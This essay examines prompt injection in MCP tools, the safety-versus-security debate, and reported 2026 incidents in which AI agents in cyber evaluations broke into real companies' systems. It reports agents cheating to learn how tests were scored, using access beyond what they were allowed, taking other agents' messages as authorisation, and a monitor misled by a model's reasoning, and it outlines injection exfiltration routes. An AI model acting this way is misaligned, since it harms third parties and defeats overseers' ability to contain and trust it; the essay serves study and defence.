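The MCP demonstrations of 2025 became known as security problems. That description fits most of them, because someone wrote text meant to make a model act against its user. It fits less well when an assistant does similar damage by mistake, and it leaves out much of what happened in 2026, when AI agents entered real companies' systems without an outsider telling them to.

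### Harm with and without an adversary

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two fields by intent. Security protects a system from deliberate attacks, while safety concerns unintended harm, such as harm from a malfunction or a badly specified goal. In the paper's example, Alice sends Bob a message. If she fears noise on the line, she can add a checksum, a number computed from the message that lets Bob detect accidental changes. A checksum doesn't reliably reveal deliberate changes by Eve, because she can compute a new one to match her altered message. Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key to protect against Eve.

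Similarly, instructing a model not to pass data between MCP servers may prevent a careless mix-up but does little to stop an attacker.

Lin and colleagues class prompt injection as a security problem. The redirected email, the WhatsApp leaks and the GitHub leak all fit that description, since each involved something worth stealing, a weakness and an adversary. In each case, the researchers demonstrating the attack played the adversary.

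The same weakness can cause trouble without an adversary, as when the ChatGPT plugin AMZPRO switched a conversation into English.

Gaire and colleagues argue that MCP makes security and safety hard to separate. An attacker may plant a document, but the damage happens when the model mistakenly treats an action, such as deleting a database, as permitted. A model can also cause a breach without an attacker if it invents a tool's inputs and so sends private data to a public log.

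Such accidents may be common. Li and Zhao's *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) cites a study in which agents used no more authority than they needed in under 15 per cent of ordinary requests. One reason is that powerful tools are often easier to call. A tool restricted to one folder needs the folder's name, whereas a tool that covers the whole account may need no input. An agent that habitually picks the broader tool brings more private data into its context, where a mistake or an attacker can expose it. Narrower permissions therefore help protect against both accidents and attacks.

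### Is alignment enough?

In its GitHub post, Invariant Labs gave two reasons why aligning the model is not enough. One was that Claude 4 Opus had followed the planted request despite its safety training. The other was that security depends on where and how people use an agent, so general training "cannot anticipate the specific security requirements of every deployment scenario". The company wanted outside controls to complement the model's training.

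The first reason proves little, because one model's failure doesn't show that better training would have failed too. The second reason is stronger, but the GitHub leak is a poor example of it. Hardly any owner would want their salary made public because a stranger asked, so Claude could have refused without knowing any local rule.

For example, two companies might use agents that read issues. One company lets only its own contractors file issues and wants the agent to do what they ask. The other accepts issues from anyone. The same text could be a legitimate order at the first company and an attack at the second, and a model cannot learn from general training which company it is working for.

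Li and Zhao make this argument formally. They call the authority the user granted *A*, and an action exceeds that authority if it uses any power outside *A*. It also matters whether the instruction came from the user or from planted text. A command to delete an account looks the same regardless of its source or whether *A* covers it, so they conclude that training alone cannot make agents safe and that a program outside the model must check each action against *A*.

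The evidence comes from an experiment with planted requests, one of which presented deleting an account as part of a routine test. The original model refused, but a version trained to resist prompt injection carried out such requests 78 per cent of the time because they lacked the suspicious wording it had learned to detect.

But this conclusion is too strong. The command doesn't show what the user permitted, but the rest of the model's context may. A user can state what they want, and a client can label which text came from a tool. Someone also has to specify *A* for the outside program, and Li and Zhao list doing so for open-ended tasks as an unsolved problem.

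The opposing view is that an assistant is not properly aligned with its user if it cannot tell the user's wishes from a stranger's. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* gives a similar explanation of injection, in which the software marks a web page as data from a tool but the model treats it as an instruction from the user. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls injection "a failure of instruction authority" and a safety problem, although it recommends controls outside the model. Even Lin and colleagues describe an overly trusting model as an alignment problem that makes injection easier.

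Formal definitions of an attack can raise the same question. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), a customer orders a company's service agent to ignore its instructions and explain how the company sets prices. The customer is an authorised user, so the request counts as an attack only because it conflicts with what the developer wants. To recognise the attack, the agent has to know whose wishes take priority.

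AI developers have worked on both model training and system safeguards. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) lists safety training, which includes teaching models to distinguish trusted from untrusted instructions, alongside monitoring, sandboxes and requests for confirmation. *Aligning LLMs to Be Robust Against Prompt Injection* (2024) introduced SecAlign, which adapts the common alignment method of training a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

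One way to test the two views is to put the rules of a particular deployment into the model's context. If the model was failing only because it lacked them, it should now behave well, but if it still follows the stranger's instructions, the fault lies in the model.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, came close to running this test. They wrote 4,200 pairs of emails for an assistant that could send replies. In one condition the user asked only for a summary, and in the other the user authorised replies. The table shows how often the assistant sent a reply when the user had asked only for a summary:

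| Model | Email claims prior authority | Email makes no such claim |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.0% | 49.8% |
| The same model with SecAlign training | 88.2% | 85.1% |

The user's wishes were in the context, so missing information does not fully explain these failures. Training against injection also made the model worse at respecting what the user had authorised. But the assistant's standing instructions also allowed it to act on verifiable company policy, so it may have misunderstood what was permitted, and Llama 3.3 is an old model. Shaikh and Montaruli report that attacks succeeded much less often against the newest Claude models, which suggests that training can do a lot to prevent known attacks.

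Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also explain why training may never be enough. Suppose an email requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. If the agent accepts such claims, attackers will make false ones, and if it rejects them all, it will block genuine refunds. An automated attacker that exploited this uncertainty succeeded against an email assistant 96.7 per cent of the time, compared with under 1 per cent for a fixed set of attacks.

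Fixed rules outside the model have the same difficulty. For example, a limit of one repository per session can block legitimate work. A human clerk could phone the department head to check a request, and whoever deploys an agent has to give it a way to check too. To that extent, Invariant Labs was right that alignment is not enough, since even a model fully aligned with its user cannot verify every claim it reads.

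### Is prompt injection a vulnerability?

Security specialists disagree about whether to call prompt injection a vulnerability. The label matters because companies ask researchers to report vulnerabilities privately, sometimes pay for the reports, and are expected to fix the problem.

Michael Bargury objected to this routine in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*. A company can block the reported prompt, but he wrote that another will work, often the same day. Calling the problem fixed then gives users false confidence. He compared prompt injections to malware, which researchers share publicly instead of reporting each new variant to Microsoft or Apple as a flaw in the operating system. He would keep private disclosure for an agent's architectural flaws, which its maker may have introduced by accident.

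The MCP cases include problems of both kinds. A private report could have helped Cursor's maker correct its approval dialog, but not the tendency of models to follow planted text. Bargury does not discuss the main drawback of publishing successful prompts, which is that attackers can copy them.

Joseph Thacker, who looks for security flaws in return for rewards, thinks people usually misidentify the flaw. According to Thacker, in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, injection is only the means of delivery around 95 per cent of the time, and the real vulnerability is what the application lets the model do next. He gives the example of an assistant that summarises email. A malicious message might make it leak the summary in three ways, each with its own remedy:

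- It might display an image from the attacker's website, which the application can prevent by blocking outside images.
- It might email the summary to the attacker, which the application can prevent by asking the user to approve outgoing mail.
- It might open a web address containing the summary, which the application can prevent by restricting the addresses it opens.

A company that treats reports of these leaks as duplicates may fix only one leak and pay for only one report. Thacker says such decisions have cost him and his friends money. His figure of 95 per cent is an estimate, but his account fits the GitHub leak well, since narrower permissions would have prevented it.

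The security description fits less well when the product is the model's judgement. Thacker's exception is an AI system that reviews security logs. An attacker who can write to the logs might cause it to ignore a real threat, and restricting its tools would not prevent this. There is a similar problem with the poisoned description that Trail of Bits imagined, which would make a model write insecure code. For such cases Thacker recommends better instructions, input filters and "better model alignment training", and otherwise accepting the risk.

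Daniel Miessler, a friend of Thacker's, disagreed. *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?* (Miessler, 2025) argues that a weakness is still a vulnerability when people have to live with it. His example is the Pope, who is vulnerable when he walks among crowds, even though his work requires it and he accepts the risk. Miessler also points out that everyone calls SQL injection a vulnerability, although it arises from the same confusion of instructions and data. He worries that if people see prompt injection as just part of how language models work, they will stop looking for designs that remove it.

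The two men mostly agree on the facts. Thacker accepts that prompt injection may be unavoidable, and Miessler accepts that a bug bounty report should show a specific attack and its effect. Thacker's usage is more helpful to a company deciding what to fix, and Miessler's is more helpful to one deciding whether to deploy an agent at all. The comparison with SQL injection supports Miessler's choice of word, though he concedes that the fix for SQL injection isn't available for prompt injection.

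### Agents that entered real systems in 2026

This dispute assumes an attacker. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone directing them to. OpenAI had been running the agents in a test of how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. It had intended to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet.

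In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

Many of the agents could not solve their tasks in the intended way and looked for ways to cheat. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the test was scored. They often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to analyse the records, so they expect that some errors remain.

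Anthropic then searched its own tests and found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models were doing exercises that required them to break into a fictional target. According to their instructions, they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

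Anthropic's explanation changed as it investigated. In July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the first three cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both operational security and the models' behaviour.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic also concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. It found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions and no goal beyond the exercise. The configuration error was still the immediate cause.

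Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos had described the OpenAI case as "more of a containment story than an attacker story". In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, he drew the same lessons from Anthropic's first disclosure. Containment explains how the models reached real systems, but not why they attacked them, which Anthropic tries to explain in its later assessment.

By Lin and colleagues' definition, these were safety failures at OpenAI and Anthropic, because nobody intended the harm. For Hugging Face, the incident was also a security breach, because an intruder had entered its systems without permission. Its staff had to shut the intruder out whether or not a person was behind it.

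The OpenAI case also partly resembled prompt injection. Wijk and colleagues suggest that agents may have taken one another's messages as instructions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then treated another agent's go-ahead as authorisation, though neither agent had the authority to permit this. Unlike a prompt injection, however, the go-ahead came from another participant in the tests rather than from an outsider who had planted a message.

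### Which of the 2025 remedies would have helped?

Defences against poisoned tool descriptions would have helped little. Nobody had tampered with a tool's description, so pinning would have had nothing to detect. Scanning incoming text for planted instructions would have found nothing in Anthropic's cases. It might have blocked some of the messages between OpenAI's agents, but the first agents were looking for ways to cheat before they had any messages to read.

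Restricting what an agent can reach would have helped much more. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. But OpenAI had denied its agents internet access, and they obtained it by exploiting flaws in a service they used to install software. In the MCP demonstrations, the model instead misused access that the user had given it. A rule such as one repository per session checks only the calls that pass through it, so an agent can avoid it by finding another route.

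A person could not practically have approved every action, because Anthropic's runs each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Automatic checks are more realistic. Anthropic estimates that the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents it studied in depth. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Neither company was using these checks in the tests.

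Invariant Labs' 2025 recommendation of continuous monitoring still applies, but a monitor can make the same mistake as the model. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

Other remedies address the models' own behaviour, which the MCP advice of 2025 largely left to model developers. Anthropic and OpenAI are both training models to stop when a task is impossible. Anthropic also asks outside testers to confirm that each exercise has a solution and to state clearly which systems are off limits. OpenAI is teaching its models to "distrust unauthorized instructions", which could help against both planted text and messages from other agents.

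There is some evidence that such training works. Anthropic had left a set of alignment exercises out of Mythos 5's training, partly because it feared they made the model lazy, and now considers this a mistake. A version trained with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the final Mythos 5. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took a severely harmful action about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for Mythos 5.

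Anthropic also reran parts of the original incidents with different information in the context. When it added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 continued even when Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Better instructions might have restrained Opus 4.7, but Mythos 5 probably needed better training or restrictions it could not bypass.
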